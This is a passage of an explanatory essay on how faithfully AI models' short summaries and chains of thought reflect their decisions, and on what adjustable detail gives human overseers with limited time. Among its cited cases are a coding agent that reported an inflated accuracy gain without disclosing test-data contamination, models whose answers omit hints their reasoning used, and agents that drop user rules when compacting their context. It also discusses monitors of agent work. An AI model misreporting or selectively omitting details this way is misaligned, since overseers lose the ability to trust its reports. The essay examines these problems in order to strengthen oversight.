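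The length of the source matters too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human and model summaries of scientific papers. The human summaries were more faithful by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.57 points for the longest third. A summary of a model's reasoning can have a very long source, because some models reason at length before answering.

### Summaries of summaries

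A model can write a page, shorten it to a paragraph, and shorten the paragraph to a sentence. Each step then starts from the previous text, including any errors in it. Models have often summarized very long documents in a similar way, by summarizing each section and then merging the summaries. OpenAI applied this process to whole books in 2021. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. They found that adding relevant passages from the original document consistently improved results for the Llama 3.1 models they tested on legal and narrative texts.

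The clearest recent figures come from *agents*, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent nears that limit, the software running it requests a summary of the work so far and discards the rest, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. The summaries are for the agent to read, not the people who oversee it.

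Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents that had to rebuild a computer program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the request for a summary included an explicit instruction to keep any constraints that should persist. Later summaries could not restore a rule once it had been lost.

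Some of this increase may come from differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models also compacted often, so they may account for many of the late summaries.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that real users had given to coding agents. The next summary left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task. If models shorten explanations in the same way, they would keep the reasons for the answer and drop those against it, such as the heart patient's normal cholesterol.

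Repeated rewriting can also change meaning gradually. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small changes in wording and fact accumulate when models repeatedly translate a text back and forth. A summary of an agent's work is also a new text in another voice, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out, and it can change what seems settled or how cautious the agent should be. "Age may have added a little weight" in a full explanation could become "age added weight" in the one-paragraph version and "age was a factor" in the one-sentence version.

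Suppose each rewriting has a 90% chance of preserving the word "slightly". After three rewritings, the chance is 73%. A sentence written directly from the original reasoning goes through only one rewriting, although it has less room for the word. This favors writing every account from the original reasoning instead of from the next longer account.

But working in sections can also help. When Yang and colleagues had Llama summarize sections separately and then merge the results, the score for the last part of its summaries rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

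### Asking for more detail

Someone who has read a short account may want a longer one. The studies described so far test only how models shorten texts, so the argument about expansion relies mostly on logic and a few clinical examples.

*KVMem* (2026) sets out the logic. Let *H* be a full history and *C*(*H*) its summary. Because a summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same one:

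> *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂.

Different histories can produce the same summary, so a model given only the summary cannot determine which history it came from. In the heart disease example, the man's ST segment was flat. Suppose another patient's ST segment slopes downward, and the model gives him the same diagnosis and one-sentence account, "his heart shows signs of poor blood supply during exercise." If a doctor asks for details and the model has only that sentence, any description it gives of the ST segment will be a guess.

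Even when the model still has the record, it can retrieve some details but not others.

| What the model can consult | Detail it adds | Where the detail comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The record | "The ST segment was flat." | The record |
| Only the one-sentence account | "The ST segment sloped downward." | A guess, which is wrong for this man |
| The record | "Normal cholesterol counted slightly against the diagnosis." | The record gives the reading, but not its influence |
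| The record | "I weighed his cholesterol against his age before I looked at the exercise test." | An invention that nobody can check against the record |

The third statement happens to be true, but only tests on changed records could have shown that. The fourth would make the longer account sound more thorough. Asking for more detail therefore works well for facts about the patient but badly for facts about the decision, which are usually what an overseer wants.

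In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, one of the model's summaries mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control." The record showed that the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would have shown worsening control. The model had replaced the actual reason with a common reason for such a decision. A doctor could catch this only because someone had written the actual reason down. In the study of heart attack calls, a model named a brain disorder that neither doctor had mentioned, apparently inferring it from the patient's confusion and history of liver disease. Sensible inferences like this are useful in a diagnosis, but in a report of what someone said or decided, they add content that wasn't in the original.

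The remedy is to keep the original material and consult it when someone asks a question. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that a better summary can't replace the original because the model writes the summary before it knows the question. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records coin tosses. A summary of fixed length must eventually lose some of the results. If the agent can search a stored copy of the history, it can recover them without keeping the whole history in its context.

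*Wait...what was I doing?* observes that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it. The same is true of people, so a short account should mention what it leaves out. For example, "Two exercise findings decided it; three other factors had small effects" is only a few words longer than the first half alone, and it shows a doctor what to ask about.

### Chains of thought as the longest account

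The most detailed account in such a store is usually the model's chain of thought. Unlike a later explanation, it exists before the answer, so it could be causally faithful. It tends to be long and repetitive, and some developers show users a summary instead, so the reasoning those users see has already been compressed once.

A model's short final response can leave out something important from its chain of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

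Young's experiment shows that someone who reads only the final response would often miss a clue that was present in the reasoning. It doesn't establish, as Young suggests, that the models recognize the influence of a hint and systematically suppress it in their answers. The prompt only asked the models to select an answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint, and a keyword count can't distinguish "the professor's view persuaded me" from "I'll ignore the professor."

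The chains of thought were incomplete as well. Young had a language model judge whether they acknowledged the hint in cases where the hint had changed the answer, and 69.7% of them did. The figure was 35.5% when the hint was a false claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

People nevertheless find summaries of reasoning more convincing than the reasoning itself. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) divided 100 participants into four groups and showed each group a different kind of account of the same five answers: DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, summaries of them, explanations based on them, or short correct derivations built by fixed rules. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5.

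| Account | Shows why the model reached its conclusion | Has no major gaps | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3.31 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.53 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.29 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Rule-built derivation | 4.86 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

Participants saw fewer gaps in the summaries than in the originals, even though summaries leave things out. A short, orderly account gives readers few chances to notice that something is missing. Participants also thought that the derivations built by rules best explained the model's conclusion, although DeepSeek-R1 hadn't produced them. Bhambri and colleagues list the question about gaps under faithfulness, but both ratings measure plausibility.

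Models can shorten reasoning without badly misrepresenting it. In *R3* (2025), Anugraha, Tang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to shorten chains of thought of more than 4,096 tokens, telling it to cut redundant loops and keep the progression of thought. Five of the researchers rated 84 of the shortened versions for faithfulness, with an average score of 2.8 out of 3. They were judging their own data, and removing repetition is much easier than reducing a chain of thought to one sentence. The ratings also measure only faithfulness to the written reasoning, so they don't establish whether that reasoning shows what drove the answer.

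### Steps that look important and steps that matter

To shorten a chain of thought well, a summarizer has to know which steps to keep. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text itself reveals this. They used small Qwen3 models and 180 mathematics problems, and measured the importance of each step as follows:

1. Stop the chain of thought just before the step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and record how often it reaches its original answer.
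2. Do the same from just after the step.
3. Subtract the first rate from the second. The result is the step's *advantage*.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model looked for a mistake twice. It first checked the problem setup, and its chance of reaching the original answer did not change. It later checked the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The two steps begin with nearly the same words, and a reader would have no obvious reason to keep one and drop the other.

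Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, fewer than 2% of steps qualified. They asked other language models to pick out these steps by reading the text, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, but mainly for solutions with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones.

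An answer can depend on a step that has a low advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that would always work out a certain part of a logical expression when evaluating it. Writing that part down doesn't raise the model's chance of success, because the model would have done so anyway, but the answer still depends on it. A summary that kept only high-advantage steps could therefore leave out an essential part of the argument. Advantage shows where the outcome was still open, but readers may also want to know which facts the answer depends on.

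By the same measure, some chains of thought contain no single step that changed the outcome. Du and colleagues asked a model for moral judgments about personal conflicts, with and without a cue that favored one side. The share of chains of thought with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. A summary of such reasoning could accurately repeat several moral considerations even though none of them had moved the model toward its judgment.

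These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly concerned mathematics, so the proportions may differ for larger models and for decisions about patients or loans. The method suits both, since it only requires restarting a model partway through its reasoning.

### Should the longest account be the standard?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives one argument for treating the chain of thought as the standard. A language model performs only a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token it produces. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. The written steps are then part of the computation, and people can inspect them more easily than the network's internal activity.

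This is a good reason to examine the chain of thought when a problem requires one, such as a long calculation. The reason is weaker for a decision such as the heart diagnosis, which a capable model could probably make without writing anything. Even Nwadike and colleagues treat the faithfulness of written reasoning as something to test rather than assume.

Length alone doesn't give an account this status either. A chain of thought can omit the hint that changed the answer, and it can include hundreds of steps that had no effect on the answer. If short accounts only had to match the chain of thought, they would have both faults too. A model could also meet the standard by repeating the reasons that took up the most space.

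The chain of thought is more useful as evidence about the shorter accounts. If it relies on a professor's opinion and the one-sentence account omits that opinion, the sentence has probably left out something that matters. If the sentence cites a factor that the chain of thought never mentions, someone should check where it came from. But when the two accounts disagree, comparing them can't show which is more faithful. Suppose the heart model's chain of thought focuses on the man's age, while its one-sentence account cites the exercise test. If tests on changed records support the sentence, it is the more faithful account, even though it summarizes the chain of thought poorly.

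## What adjustable detail gives overseers with little or much time

An *overseer* is a person or system that checks a model's decisions and can correct or stop them. Overseers seem to have the most to gain from choosing between a sentence and a page. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Overseers have limited time, and some have far less than others.
2. Short accounts let them cover more decisions.
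3. Short accounts reveal which decisions need a closer look.
4. Longer accounts of those decisions then expose the fault.

If all four premises are true, an overseer with an hour can skim every decision and study a few, while one with a week can study most of them. An invented example shows how much this depends on the third premise.

### An hour for 120 decisions

A bank's overseer has 60 minutes to check 120 loan decisions, six of which are faulty. A full review of one decision takes 5 minutes and finds 90% of faults. Reading a one-sentence explanation of a decision takes 20 seconds.

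Without short accounts, the overseer can fully review 12 decisions chosen at random and will find 12 × 6/120 × 0.9 = 0.54 faults on average. Reading all 120 short accounts takes 40 minutes and leaves time for four full reviews. If the short accounts raise suspicion about three of the six faulty decisions and none of the sound ones, the overseer can review those three and one other, and will find about 2.7 faults on average. But if no fault shows in the short accounts, the overseer can choose the four decisions no better than at random and will find 0.18 faults on average, a third of what they would have found by ignoring the short accounts.

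Let *r* be the share of faults that the short accounts reveal. The two methods break even when

> 0.9 × [6*r* + (4 − 6*r*) × (6 − 6*r*)/(120 − 6*r*)] = 0.54.

The first term in the square brackets counts the faults that the accounts reveal, and the second counts those that the remaining reviews find by chance. The solution is about 7%, so the short accounts need to reveal only about one fault in 14 to make up for the time spent reading them.

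False alarms make faults much harder to find. If the accounts reveal half the faults but also make 10% of the sound decisions look suspicious, the overseer has about 14 suspicious decisions and time to review only four. The overseer then finds 0.75 faults on average, down from 2.7. If more than about 15% of the sound decisions look suspicious, full reviews of randomly chosen decisions do better.

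The value of short accounts also depends on how much time the overseer has. The table gives the average number of faults found, assuming no false alarms.

| Time available | Random full reviews only | Short accounts first, revealing half the faults | Short accounts first, hiding every fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| 5 hours | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
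| 10 hours | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

An overseer with ten hours can review everything, so reading the short accounts first only takes time that would have been enough for eight full reviews. If the overseer has just one hour, good short accounts help a great deal, but bad ones make them miss most of the little they could have found.

### Where overseers' time goes

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how busy people check a model's work. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, about overseeing software agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. When it finished, they checked its plan and assumed it had followed the plan, looked at test results instead of the code, or skimmed the agent's summary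 of its changes. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

The time they spent also depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The first premise is therefore well supported, at least for programmers. The same person may also want a one-sentence explanation of one decision and a full account of another.

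### Whether short accounts save time

The second premise is less secure, because a short account saves time only if the reader doesn't then have to examine the material behind it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 people accept or reject nine proposed code changes with advice from GPT-4o. For some changes, participants saw only the model's recommendation. For others, they also saw its reasons, which averaged 320 words. For the rest, they could also open about 473 more words linked to particular lines of code. The amount of explanation did not significantly affect how long they took. They had the code itself to read in every case, which may have taken most of their time.

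Presentation can matter as much as length. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, people acted fastest with no explanation, and unstructured explanations delayed them more than twice as much as structured ones that were always visible. People also choose how much to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when the suggestion matched their own first choice. This is efficient if their first choice was right, but it means they check the AI's mistakes least carefully when they would have made the same ones.

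### Telling faulty decisions from sound ones

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested something close to the third premise. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering college entrance exam. Few of them could have solved the problems, but they knew enough to follow an explanation. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The five groups had 25 participants each.

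| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the summary also accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The clearer result is that every group accepted about half of the wrong answers.

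If the bank's overseer could judge loan decisions only as well as the people who read the summaries, they would suspect 49% of the faulty decisions and 34% of the sound ones. They would have about 42 suspicious decisions but time to review only four, and would find about 0.25 faults on average, less than half as many as with random full reviews. This comparison is pessimistic because the researchers deliberately chose people who couldn't check the answers themselves. With a summary, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged the answer correctly 79% of the time, compared with 52% for those who thought they might solve it given more time.

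Other experiments also found that explanations make people trust a model more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an explanation made people more likely to rely on a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's decisions became no more accurate overall.

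A model could instead select the decisions that deserve a closer look. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models as monitors that read the record of a software agent's work and point out choices the user should confirm, with the evidence for each. In one case drawn from real use, an agent cleaned up a session in a way that could delete data the user wanted to keep.

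The researchers compared monitors that read the raw record with monitors that read an organized version of it. A program builds this version using fixed rules and no language model. It groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, links related tasks, and keeps a reference to every item's original source. The organized version helped most of the eight monitors identify the important decisions and find the evidence for them.

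They also measured false alarms for three monitors. The table shows each monitor's results on records of real conversations, half of which contained a decision worth raising. The last column applies these rates to the bank example. Because the monitor does the reading, the overseer can spend the whole hour on 12 full reviews of decisions the monitor raised.

| Monitor | Record | Decisions worth raising that it raised | False alarms | Faults found in the bank example |
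|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Organized | 54% | 16% | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Organized | 58% | 30% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organized | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |

For an overseer with little time, a low rate of false alarms matters more than catching every fault. GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly everything but raised so many false alarms that following its flags would be little better than choosing at random. GLM-5.3 missed almost half of the important decisions, yet it would help this overseer most. The loan figures are only illustrative, since Sun and colleagues tested monitors on software and did not measure whether people who used them found more faults.

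### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the fourth premise. In each of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent carries out tasks in a web browser. The system's standard display lists every step with a short description, summarizes groups of steps, and includes screenshots.

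In the first study, participants used this display while the agent worked on three tasks at once. Of the 31 finished attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Many participants found the full record repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

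The second study tested three shorter displays, with the full record still available beside them. Eight participants had also taken part in the first study. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct judgments overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
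| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart showed what the agent had done, and people who missed an error often wrote that the process looked reasonable. The checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement of the task and listed assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would not bring guests. People caught the most errors with the checklist but also took the longest, partly because they returned to the full record more often to understand the context. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the difference in errors caught.

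In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants used this display for four answers and the standard one for another four, with about five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.

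The reported averages imply that this small gain came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer right answers with the new display, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. They caught errors faster with the new display, taking about 230 seconds compared with 271 for the standard one. But when they missed an error, they were also more confident in their judgment, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

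Adjustable detail therefore seems to have made these reviewers somewhat faster and more confident, but no better at finding faults. They missed nearly half of the wrong answers even with the full record and a web browser. The bank example's assumption that a full review finds 90% of faults may be optimistic. At the rate in this study, reviewers in the example would find about 40% fewer faults with every method, so the comparison between methods would stay the same.

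One reason is that a fuller list of an agent's actions doesn't show what the agent failed to do. In the first study, participants asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and the agent often didn't scroll down to the appetizer section. All 12 participants in the third study thought at least once that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough, but they had no easy way to check.

### Decisions under time pressure

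The overseers who most need short accounts are also under the most pressure, which affects how people use advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice. A score for how closely they followed the advice rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people worse at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. This effect was larger when a generative model had written the explanation than when participants saw a feature attribution.

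More time doesn't necessarily make explanations useful. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, some participants who screened résumés with a 60-second limit complained of time pressure, so the researchers repeated the experiment without a limit. Highlighting the parts of a résumé behind the AI's advice still did not help people do better. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes a test of several explanation formats with 22 clinicians diagnosing lung disease. The format affected how long they took and how much mental effort they reported, but had no significant effect on their accuracy.

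None of these experiments varied both the length of an explanation and the time allowed. They show that hurried people rely more on advice, but not whether a one-sentence explanation would help a hurried overseer more than a full page.

### When the account leaves out the fault

The usefulness of short accounts to an overseer depends on which ones are unfaithful as well as how many. Suppose 114 of the bank's 120 short accounts, or 95%, are faithful, and that a faithful account of a faulty decision is enough to raise suspicion. If the six unfaithful accounts are scattered at random, nearly all the faulty decisions will look suspicious, and the overseer's four full reviews will find about 3.6 faults on average. If the six unfaithful accounts are those of the six faulty decisions, the reviews will find only 0.18, a twentieth as many, even though 95% of the accounts are still faithful.

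Omissions are therefore most harmful when they are correlated with faults. One of several reasons to expect this correlation is that the same mistake can cause both. In the first study of the web agent, one participant ordered a pizza, and the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart when the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. In the later studies, if the agent wrongly recorded that a requirement had been met, the checklist also showed it as met.

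A model may also leave out a detail that would make someone question its result. In a test by Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to choose the best version of a classifier. It chose one trained on 80 extra examples and reported that accuracy had risen by 3.3 percentage points. Eight of those examples were altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy, so the improvement was not trustworthy, but the report didn't mention this. When the researchers repeated the task with a review procedure that made Codex trace where the examples came from, it found the problem and kept the original version.

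Training may be a third cause. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and that developers may treat those approvals as signs of success when they train the next version. Models would then learn to write accounts that raise few questions. The paper doesn't measure this predicted effect, but it follows from rewarding approval without checking whether the approved decisions were sound.

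### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to link each claim in an account to *logged evidence*, such as the relevant entry in the application. This makes distortions and inventions easier to catch. For example, an overseer can check with one click whether an applicant has missed three payments, as the account claims. But links don't reveal omitted reasons, and a link to the savings figure in the application doesn't prove that the figure influenced the decision. The mere presence of evidence may also reassure people. One participant in the second web agent study accepted a wrong answer because there seemed to be evidence for every criterion they could think of.

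Following links also takes time that a busy overseer may not have. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions, then answered them again after searching the medical literature. The share of correct answers rose by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but only 10 points under high pressure. Following a link to a specific passage should be faster than searching, but overseers still have to read and interpret the passage.

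*Random full reviews* don't depend on the short accounts, so they can find faults even when those accounts reveal none. However, they find few. If the bank's overseer reserves one of the four full reviews for a randomly chosen decision, and the short accounts reveal no faults, that review will find a fault about once every 22 hours. Twenty overseers doing the same would together find nearly one an hour. The bank could then check the short accounts of those faulty decisions to estimate how many faults such accounts reveal. The whole method depends on that figure.

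Mitchell and colleagues suggest a faster way to test overseers by planting known errors and seeing who catches them. This could also test the short accounts, but if someone plants an error by changing a sound refusal to an approval, it will be easy to spot because the account will contradict the decision. A better test would use decisions the model itself got wrong, together with its own accounts of them.

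A *second model* could write the short accounts, so that the model that made the decision doesn't also control how the overseer sees it. How much this helps depends on what the second model reads. If it reads only the first model's one-page account, it will repeat any false reason on that page. In Palod and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini summarized DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and people who read the summaries still accepted 51% of the wrong answers. A second model that reads the application and the log may notice what the first left out, but it may also overlook the same things. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same task to two agents and trusted them more when their reports matched. Matching reports justify more trust only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

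The last remedy is to draw every level of detail from a *fixed record*, such as the organized record in Sun and colleagues' study. A reader can then move from a sentence to its source without asking the model to explain itself again. But all the accounts inherit the record's errors, as they do in the older methods that compute every level from one source. In the pizza order, a one-sentence account and a one-page account drawn from the log would both have reported three items, and only the browser showed the error. A record should therefore include evidence from outside the model, such as screenshots, database entries and the model's answers to changed versions of an application.

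Evidence links and a fixed record help an overseer check the claims in an account, and a second model may detect some of the omissions. Only random full reviews can show how often all three have failed. A bank that doesn't know whether its short accounts reveal 5% or 50% of faults should start with random full reviews, because that rate determines whether the short accounts are worth reading.

### Overreliance on easy summaries

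Someone could object that short accounts make oversight worse by making it feel easy. An overseer who has read 120 reassuring sentences may feel that they have checked every decision described. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who repeatedly approve an agent's work stop paying close attention, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. They also cite evidence that people lose the skills for careful review when they rarely use them. In the web agent study, people became more confident in wrong judgments, as the objection predicts.

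Long accounts may also lead to overreliance. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In Gao and colleagues' code review study, average trust was highest with the longest explanations, at 3.99 out of 5, and lowest with the recommendation alone, at 3.41. Participants agreed with the AI most often at the middle level of detail, so further detail may have made some of them more critical. But the researchers didn't measure how many of the AI's errors participants caught, and a flaw in how they assigned the tasks makes the comparison less certain.

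The other reply is that overseers without a short account rarely read a long one carefully. The developers in the interview study skimmed whatever they had. In the bank example, an overseer who ignores the short accounts leaves 108 of the 120 decisions unchecked, while one who reads them first leaves 116 without a full review. The danger is that the overseer, or the bank, will count those 116 as approved. Short accounts are much easier to defend as a way to choose which decisions to review than as grounds for approving the rest.

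This answers the objection only if overseers remain willing to disagree with what they read. Giving them the strongest reason against each decision as well as the reason for it may help, as it seems to have done in Palod and colleagues' study. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's, though they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that require this. Spending even ten seconds on this for each of the bank's 120 decisions would use up the 20 minutes left for full reviews. Doing it for 12 randomly chosen decisions would take two minutes and leave time for three full reviews.
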